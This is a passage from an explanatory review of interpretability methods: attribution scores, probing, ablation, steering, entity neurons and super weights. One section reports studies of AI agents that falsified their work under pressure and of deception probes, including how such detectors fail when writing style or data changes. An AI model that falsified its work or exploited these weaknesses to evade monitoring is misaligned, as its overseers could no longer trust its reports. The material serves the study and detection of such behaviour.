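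This reply seems right but incomplete, because other conventions are possible. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mentions Banzhaf values, which average a part's contribution over all possible groups of the other parts instead of over all orders. If any one of three neurons is enough to produce an output of 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, because adding it changes the output for only one of the four possible groups of the other two neurons, the empty group. The three Banzhaf values add up to 3/4, not the full output of 1. That shortfall would be a serious fault when splitting a taxi bill but may not matter when ranking neurons.

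People who share a bill, like Ann and Ben, also need a rule they can all accept as fair, but nobody is wronged if a neuron gets too little credit. So a convention for neurons has to be justified by its usefulness. Researchers can test, for example, whether it helps people predict what the network will do when something changes.

### Maps that survive a scrambled network

One basic test of an attribution method is whether its results depend on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that a method rates as most important. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. By the end, this had erased everything the network learned in training, so a useful map should have looked very different.

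Maps based on plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on its way back through the network, stayed almost the same. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores soon bore no relation to the original signs, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. This is probably because the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the bird's shape appears in the map whatever the gradients are.

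In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as a person might expect for a network that had learned to read digits. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, also produced pictures similar to some of the saliency maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the original test results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed modified tests in which images contained several objects and only one determined the label, so failing the original test doesn't prove that a method is useless. The original experiments still show that a map can look convincing when the network has learned nothing. A list of important neurons could mislead in the same way, since a score that multiplies by the activation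 may favour neurons just because they are very active.

### When methods disagree

Attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used attribution in their work, 21 of whom said they had often seen such disagreements. One described a loan refusal in which one explanation counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason against it.

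Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. With images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or individual pixels. Two methods that scored patches ranked them very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

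Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the OR network, gradient times activation gives 0 and integrated gradients gives 0.5 because they measure different things. But people need to know which measure they want, and many don't. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

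### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; final version 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether scores can predict if a small rise in an applicant's income will raise or lower the model's output. They proved that, under two assumptions, no complete and linear method can guarantee a better answer than random guessing. This result covers both integrated gradients and SHAP.

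The first assumption is that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user cares about. A black image used as the baseline is usually far enough away. The second is that the model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the current input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks meet this condition if they are large enough.

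An example with one input shows how the proof works. If the current input is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness forces the score to be F(1) − F(0), whatever values F takes between them.

- Model A outputs x, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1, and its score is 1.
- Model B rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls by 2 for each further unit of x. At x = 1 its output is also 1, so its score is 1 too.

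If x increases to 1.1, model A's output rises to 1.1 and model B's falls to 0.8. The score is the same for both, so nobody could use it to tell which model they had. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always build such a pair, for any two behaviours near the input and any score. In their terms, every rule for reading the scores satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

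The rule is judged here by its worst chance of being right about a rising model and its worst chance of being right about a falling one. If a rule is right at least 90% of the time about every rising model, it is right at most about 10% of the time about some falling models. A coin toss does equally well, with a 50% chance for each kind.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all their experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. Results also depended on the baseline. Integrated gradients usually did worse when every feature started from zero than when each started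 from its lowest value, and there was no way to know this in advance.

The theorem shows that we can't infer from a feature's positive score that more of the feature would raise the output. A score of 1 still correctly measures how much the outputs of models A and B changed between the baseline and the input. The theorem is about inputs, but the same reasoning should apply to neurons if we treat a hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network and the rest is flexible enough.

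Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly by changing its input and running it again. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply. For a single neuron, one extra run is enough to show whether a particular change affects the output.

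A related problem arises when inputs carry nearly the same information, such as salary and total income. If someone trains a network twice, one version may rely mainly on salary and the other on income. A ranking that is faithful to each network must then differ between them, so it can't also be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attribution can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving credit to groups instead. Group credit would remove the difficulty in the toy networks, because a and b together get a score of 1 in both, starting from zero.

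### Language neurons in 17 models

An August 2026 audit shows how much the choice of score can matter inside language models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons that specialise in Chinese or English in 17 models from five developers. They ranked neurons by the size of gradient times activation, switched off the top fraction for one language, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language. They chose the neurons using some sentences and tested the effects on others.

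Neuroscientists call the strongest result of this kind a double dissociation. Here, that would mean that switching off either language's neurons hurts that language more than the other. This held for the Chinese neurons in all 17 models, but the effect was statistically significant for the English neurons in only five, so only five showed a full double dissociation.

How localised English looks depends on the score used to choose neurons. Wu and colleagues also tried a different score in nine of the models, ranking neurons by how much more active they were in one language than in the other. With this score, the Chinese half and the English half each held in seven of the nine models, so English looked about as localised as Chinese. The earlier results therefore don't establish that models keep Chinese in separate neurons and spread English throughout the network. The audit compared the effects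 of switching off the neurons each score chose, not the lists of neurons themselves, but the lists must have differed for the effects to differ.

The two scores measure different kinds of importance. A neuron can be very active in English text without affecting the prediction much, or affect it a great deal while being only moderately active. When Wu and colleagues combined the two halves and used gradient times activation, switching off neurons for a language hurt that language more than the other in all 17 models. Some neurons therefore do seem to matter more for one language, although a list of "the English neurons" also depends on the method used to find them. The tests used only 12 sentences per language, which may be too few to detect weaker effects.

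### A list of suspects

Attribution is better at narrowing a search. Dhamdhere and colleagues ranked the filters in an image classifier by conductance and switched off the highest-ranked ones for each of 100 images. On average, switching off 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters changed its answer, and only three images needed more than ten. When the filters were ranked by internal influence, a rival score, switching off the top ten changed the answer for only five of the 100 images.

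Ghorbani and Zou found something similar for overall accuracy. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. But influence isn't always concentrated in so few filters. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that many filters influenced each answer in a network that judged whether reviews were positive.

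Gradient times activation takes little computation and may be enough to predict what happens when one part is switched off. In Dhamdhere and colleagues' classifier, it had a correlation of 0.92 with the effects of removing single filters, compared with 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. They point out that this comparison favours it, because removing one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient. Gradient times activation and single removal would both give zero to the two neurons in the OR network, so a shortlist based on either method could leave out a pair that produced the entire output. Integrated gradients or Shapley values from a baseline of zero would include both neurons, and switching them off separately and together would then show that each is a backup for the other.

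Testing pairs is practical only after a search like this. The neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, while a shortlist of 100 neurons forms 4,950.

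## If information can be read from a layer or neuron, does the network use it?

Attribution works back from an output to the network's parts, while probing looks for activations that reveal a chosen concept, such as "this request is harmful". Probes take little compute and are often very accurate, so their results are easy to overinterpret.

### Training a probe

Suppose we want to know whether layer 15 of a chatbot carries information about harmful requests. We collect 1,000 requests, half of them harmful, and label each one. We then run the chatbot on every request and save the residual stream after layer 15 at the last token, which gives us a vector h. A linear probe turns that vector into a probability:

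$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights w and constant b, so the chatbot doesn't change. If h had two coordinates, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, then h = (1, 0.5) would give 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which σ turns into a probability of 73%.

We train the probe on 800 requests, choosing the w and b that make the correct labels most probable, and test it on the other 200. We test on separate requests because a probe that reads thousands of coordinates can fit 800 labels by coincidence. If we repeat this at every layer, we can plot accuracy against depth.

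### What a peak in the curve means

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. They trained probes at 16 successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to identify what was in a picture. The probes' error fell almost steadily, from 94% at the first depth to 31% at the last.

When such a curve peaks at one layer, people are tempted to say that the concept "lives" there. Alain and Bengio's own reasoning shows why this doesn't follow. Each stage of an image classifier works only from what earlier stages pass on, so it can't add information about the picture. Whatever a probe reads at the last depth was already in the pixels, but in a form that a weighted sum couldn't use. The peak shows where the information is easiest to read. (In a transformer, one token's vector can gain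 information that attention brings from other tokens, but a layer as a whole can't gain any about the input.)

Even an untrained layer can make a concept easier to read. Alain and Bengio tested a network for recognising handwritten digits while its weights were still random, and found that the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) made the best-known claim about layers in a language model in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. Older language software worked in a fixed order, first labelling parts of speech, then parsing the sentence, and later working out who did what and which words referred to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues trained probes for eight such tasks on BERT and found the information in roughly the same order, with grammar in earlier layers and meaning in later ones. In the abstract, they call these the regions "responsible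 for each step", but in the body of the paper they warn that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't tell us how the network uses it.

Tenney and colleagues' two measures also located the information in different layers. For the first, they trained a probe on all 24 layers together and recorded how much weight each layer received. For many tasks, the weight was concentrated in layers 9 to 20. For the second, they added layers one at a time and recorded how much each improved the probe. The largest gains typically came in layers 1 to 7, which they think is because shallow clues are enough for the easy examples. The order of the tasks was similar on both measures, so it is better supported than any claim about a particular layer.

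### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A high score may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network represents. For example, "the" is always a determiner, so a probe that can identify the word can memorise its part of speech, even if the network represents nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it fixed, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. The network can't represent these invented tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

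| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary tags almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

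Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that relies on memorising them. When they replaced ELMo's trained layers with untrained ones, the linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy.

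Other researchers have criticised the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags can produce a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. The control score depends on the network as well as the probe, so subtracting it doesn't cleanly remove the probe's contribution. Selectivity still seems useful for rejecting probes that can memorise almost anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network itself encodes the property, but even a perfectly selective probe could be reading information that the network never uses.

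### Removing the information

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, took the direction it relied on, and removed that direction from the vectors. If w has length 1, the calculation is

$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w.$$

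For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then w · h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's weighted sum is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the same procedure would make it 0 for any other vector. A new probe might still detect the property along another direction, so the researchers repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

They then measured how often BERT predicted the right word. In this version of the experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right about 94% of the time before they removed anything. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

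| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify where phrases began from BERT's representations far better than chance, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal. Six is a small sample, but the phrase result alone shows that readable information can be unnecessary. They removed the information at the end of the network, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier.

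Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from one layer at a time, and the results only partly matched the pipeline. According to the pipeline, parts of speech should have mattered most in early layers. When BERT could see the word, a probe could read its part of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. When the word was hidden, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the end. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to where the information mattered. The comparison with the pipeline isn't exact, because Tenney and colleagues' main results came from a larger version of BERT.

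The removal method also has problems. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests and found that the original procedure removed hundreds of directions, damaging much else in the vectors. In two of the three tests, removing random directions hurt BERT more than removing the targeted ones. For detailed part-of-speech tags, BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell to 14.6% after targeted removal and to 4.9% after random removal, so the test gave no evidence that BERT relies on those tags in particular.

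Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction for each label, based on the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for the rest. LEACE provably removes all the information a linear probe could use. With both methods, targeted removal did more damage than random removal in all three tests, but much less than it had with the original method. For the 12 broad parts of speech, word accuracy fell by 21 percentage points with the original method, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. BERT seems to use parts of speech, though less than the first experiments suggested.

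These methods remove only what a linear probe can read. Elazar and colleagues sometimes found that a property they had removed at one layer was readable again at a later one, so the network must have kept it in another form. Removal can also take away information that is only correlated with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. To check for this, they gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final step, which usually restored its accuracy.

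### How few neurons are enough?

An ordinary probe reads a whole layer, while a sparse probe can use only a fixed number of neurons, so it can point to individual ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used sparse probes to look for more than 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some properties could be detected from a single neuron, and others took a few. For example, three neurons in one layer each responded to the phrase "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases. Adding their activations together picked out "social security" almost perfectly.

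A neuron that does well in such a test may still have a different role from the one the probe suggests. One neuron's activations distinguished the titles of scientific papers from other text very well, but titles accounted for less than half of those activations. The rest were for section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score much.

The researchers also switched off neurons that responded to French. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, this raised the model's loss on French text by 8%. In the largest, with about 524,000, switching off one such neuron raised it by only 0.2%. Neurons can therefore be excellent indicators of French in both models while mattering much less in the larger one.

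Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, asked how few activations a probe needs to recognise a grammatical sentence. They made ungrammatical sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words in ordinary ones, trained probes to tell the two kinds apart, and tested the probes on sentences that linguists had collected. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored a randomly chosen grammatical sentence higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one about 76% of the time. Using the model's own probability for each sentence as the score gave about 60%, and guessing gives 50%. This measure is called AUC or AUROC.

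To find the most useful activations, they joined the vectors from all layers and trained a probe with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. They kept about 10 activations, or 0.01% of the total, and trained a new probe on those alone. The new probe still worked well, but probes trained on random sets of the same size also did better than chance. The advantage of the chosen set was largest when the sets were smallest. A few activations therefore carried an unusually large share of a signal that was present almost everywhere, and even the chosen activations came from many layers.

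Wang and colleagues call these activations neurons, but they are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons in an MLP block. Random sets may have done so well partly because the stream can carry the same information through many layers. These probing results show that about 10 activations are enough to recognise much of what makes a sentence grammatical, but not that the model uses those activations when it writes.

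### Probes as detectors

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the network uses the information. A company that wants to flag deceptive behaviour needs only a signal that reliably accompanies it, and a linear probe adds little more than one weighted sum to the model's computation.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that sometimes falsified their work under pressure. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, which means it almost always scored a case of falsification higher than a neutral one. How many cases it caught depended on how many false alarms were allowed. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. For 10,000 neutral turns and 100 runs with falsification, the first threshold would catch about 57 of those runs and raise 200 false alarms, while the second would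 catch about 19 and raise 100.

The agents in this test ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of what Gemini had done. Those activations could not have caused Gemini to falsify anything, because they were in a different network. The probe detected evidence of falsification in the record, as a human reader might.

Probes can also fail on unfamiliar material. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports deception probes that were nearly perfect on data like their training examples. The best score was 0.992 on a new dataset where, as in training, the instructions determined whether an answer was deceptive. The best score was only 0.706 on role-play data, where the deception was in the answer itself. An earlier Apollo Research probe scored 0.964 on the same role-play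 data with a much larger model, so model size may matter.

More varied training data can fix some of these failures. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes that scored at least 0.998 failed badly when the writing style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the average score back to about 0.98, even for styles not used in training. Kumar also found that a single direction captured only part of the signal, with scores of 0.61 to 0.80, so even an accurate deception detector may not correspond to one "deception direction".

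### Why a good detector can miss the cause

A perfectly accurate probe can mislead us about what a network uses. Suppose neuron 1's activation is the length of a request, plus 1 if the request is harmful, and neuron 2's activation is just the length. A harmful request of length 3 gives activations of 4 and 3, while a harmless one of length 4 gives 4 and 4, so neuron 1's activation alone doesn't distinguish them. A probe that subtracts the second activation from the first outputs 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one.

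This probe is always right, and it gives the two neurons weights of equal size. But if a request's length is unrelated to whether it is harmful, neuron 2 carries no information about harm by itself and only helps the probe cancel out length. If the later layers read only neuron 2, and use it to set the length of the reply, the network's output doesn't depend on harm, even though the probe is still always right.

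Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for a gap between what can be read from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations and what the model uses. They told the model to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false. An existing probe could read from its activations whether a statement was true. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then ranked the features once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

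Switching off features that were high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many Tiwari and colleagues removed. Switching off the same number of features that were high only on the probe's list changed about 6%, and switching off random features changed 1%. In a stricter test, they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The gap was smaller, with 12% of answers changing for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features. The features that were high only on the probe's list therefore had some effect, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features mattered most.

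Sometimes the same direction both reveals a behaviour and controls it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that this was true for the format of a model's answers but not for hallucination. One direction detected hallucination perfectly, but the direction that changed the model's behaviour scored only about 0.7 as a detector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, in every model it tested, the best direction for reading a concept was not the best one for changing the output.

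Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, suggest that a probe can find a direction with little effect on the output because it is trained only to separate the labels, whether or not the rest of the network responds to that direction. In four language models, they measured how much the output responded to small changes in the residual stream in different directions. Most of the sensitivity was concentrated in about 23 to 47 directions, or roughly 1% of the total, and these varied with the context. When they restricted probes to the sensitive directions, the probes became only 3% less accurate at detecting concepts, while their typical effect on the output rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Much of the information was therefore available in directions that affect the output, but ordinary probes often used other directions.

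## What happens when one part is switched off or turned up?

Probes only read activations, so researchers test whether the output depends on a part by changing that part and running the network again. Sometimes changing a single neuron, or even a single weight, makes an enormous difference to the output. In other cases, researchers can remove any one of the neurons that contribute to an answer with almost no effect on the output.

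### Changing an activation

Zero ablation sets a part's activation to zero to test whether the output depends on the part contributing anything at all. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average to test whether its variation matters. Activation patching replaces it with the activation from another input to test whether the difference between the two inputs matters at that part. When the other input is an arbitrary piece of text, researchers call this resample ablation. Steering adds to the activation or multiplies it to test whether the part can control the output.

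Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They studied language models judging whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, changing the activation to v is a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

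A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the value it had on the partner. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on "Paris is in France", 1 on "Paris is in Spain", and 1.5 on average. These are the doses for the first statement:

| Change | New activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Patching from the false statement | 1 | −1 |
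| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 |
| Steering, by adding 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Steering, by multiplying by −3 | −9 | −11 |

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero, which here moves it twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement does. If the model then answers "false", the cause could be an unusually strong signal of falsehood rather than a lack of information from the neuron.

The other methods can create unnatural states too. Replacing a neuron's value with its average can give it a value it never takes, such as 5 for a neuron that is always either 0 or 10. Patching uses a value the neuron really had, but can combine it with activations that never normally occur alongside it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that an ablated network may contain a combination of activations that no input could produce. The network wasn't trained on such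 combinations, so it may respond erratically.

### A strong push to one neuron

Steering can take a network especially far from its normal states. In one experiment, researchers turned each of a language model's 442,368 MLP neurons up, then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 were off-topic.

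A neuron that changes the model's identity when pushed may normally do something else, so we can't conclude that the model has tens of thousands of neurons for its identity. Pushing a neuron adds its fixed vector to the residual stream, possibly in an amount that ordinary text never produces, and later layers respond to the total. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 when a text mentions ships, and its vector overlaps by 0.05 with a direction that makes the model write as a sailor. Normally, the neuron contributes only 0.05 to that direction. If we push its activation to 100, it contributes 5, which may be enough to change the reply. This would show what the push can do, but to learn the neuron's normal role, we would need to see what activates it in ordinary text and what changes there without it.

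### A neuron for Barack Obama

Some neurons do seem to have a specific role that researchers can both block and trigger. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", which are neurons tied to one person, place or other named thing, like the hypothetical grandmother cell in brains. They chose 200 popular names and put each into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". They then looked for the neuron with the most unusual and consistent activation at the end of the name, using the score

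$$S = \frac{(\text{average of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z},$$

where z measures how far the activation is from its usual level. A neuron whose z averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with the same average and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the names. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and "Paris" led to the same neuron in several scripts, so these neurons don't just detect one string of letters. But some entities in the list of entity cells share a neuron, such as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, or Troy and Helen of Troy. In those cases, the neuron may respond to the last word of the name and not to a particular entity.

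Yona and colleagues first tested whether suppressing a neuron would stop the model from recalling facts about its entity. They multiplied the neuron's activation by factors as low as −3. Suppressing the Obama neuron cut a measure of recall about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while the same measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, suppression substantially damaged recall of the matching entity without destabilising the model.

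Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 is a harsher test than ordinary ablation. An activation of 5 becomes −15, so the neuron subtracts three times as much as it normally adds. The result shows that these neurons can block recall, but it doesn't show that recall would fail without them.

In the second test, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the vector at X to an average over many entities, then turned on a single neuron. They counted an answer as recovered if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. On 109 questions that the model had got right with the name present, turning on the neuron for the missing name recovered 63.3% of the answers. Turning on another entity's neuron recovered 1.8%, as did using the average vector alone.

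The 63.3% is probably too high, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200, and reported the best. A strength of 200 means 200 times the neuron's normal difference from the average, which is far outside its usual range. But nine independent attempts with a 1.8% chance each would produce at least one success only about 15% of the time, so luck in choosing the strength can't easily explain the gap.

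The results were weaker in most other models. The table shows how many of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test in each model, and how many of the corresponding entities also passed an injection test using up to five neurons.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
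| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Yona and colleagues describe even Qwen2.5-7B's entity cells as points of access to knowledge that other parts of the network hold. Turning on the Obama neuron may be enough to make the model name Obama's spouse, but only because the rest of the network can supply the name.

Ahmad and colleagues found a neuron with a broader role in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured how strongly the model favoured the right verdict on a true statement and on its false counterpart, then added the two margins. Swapping the activations of one neuron in layer 18 between the statements cut the total from 7.78 to 3.67, a fall of 52.7%. In models from three other families, a similar fall required two neurons.

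A swap removes the neuron's information and adds an equal amount of wrong information. If the effect is proportional to the dose, setting the neuron to the midpoint would do about half as much damage, or roughly a quarter of the total. That is still a remarkable share for one neuron. But even after the full swap, the rest of the model kept its output leaning towards the right verdict on average.

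### One weight that wrecks a model

The most dramatic effects come from individual weights, which are smaller parts than neurons. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting one of Llama-7B's billions of weights to zero left the model unable to write sensible text. Its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. Its perplexity on text from Wikipedia, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When they removed 7,000 other weights, including some larger ones, average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

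This "super weight" is in an early MLP block, where it multiplies an already large activation, producing an enormous value in one coordinate of the residual stream that persists through the later layers. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored that value, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the value explains only part of the weight's importance. They also found that the weight holds down the probability of very common tokens. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

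The super weight is necessary for almost everything the model does, so it doesn't explain any particular answer.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using locations that Yu and colleagues had published. In Mistral-7B, removing one weight was enough to cause it. In five other models, removing the two largest weights in the relevant matrices had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues did not search them with Yu and colleagues' method, which looks for sudden spikes in activations instead of picking the largest weights.

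Training the weights that can break a model doesn't necessarily improve it. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 top-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, its accuracy on a science test fell from 61% to 26%, about the same as guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64%, although they ran this comparison only once.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

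The main evidence against looking for a single responsible neuron comes from groups of neurons that can replace one another. Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026). For each of ten million prompts, they used gradient times activation to pick the five most important neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that were picked together more often than chance would predict, used an algorithm to divide the linked neurons into "communities", and tested these communities on new prompts.

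One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose words that begin with a vowel sound after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction was "essential", at 75%. With the six neurons switched off, the top prediction was "crucial", at 33%.

To measure such changes, Shilov and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original probability p of each possible next word with its new probability q:

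$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{\text{words}} p \,\ln\frac{p}{q}.$$

A divergence of 0 means nothing changed. If a word's probability drops from 100% to 50%, the divergence is about 0.7.

Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons made almost no difference. The researchers then switched off nearly all of the 86,016 neurons in the same six MLP blocks, keeping the original six and four others that are important on a large share of all prompts. The median divergence was only 0.053, so these few neurons were almost enough to preserve the prediction. But they were sufficient only within those six blocks, because the attention heads and all the other MLP blocks were still working.

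Shilov and colleagues next removed every possible combination of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with most of the other neurons in those blocks already off. The last column shows what each average divergence would mean if the model had originally been certain of the next word.

| Neurons removed from the six | Average divergence | New probability of a word that was certain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 94% |
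| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 | 93% to 94% |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 | 52% |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 | 11% |
| All except layer 14 | 0.68 | 51% |
| All six | 4.56 | 1% |

The neuron in layer 14 has the largest effect on its own, as the fifth row shows, but removing it alone does almost no damage because the others compensate. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 can produce most of the effect without the other four, with a divergence of about 0.2. Ablating one neuron at a time would therefore reveal almost nothing, as with the toy OR network.

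Some communities have less backup. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so that neuron is critical within its group.

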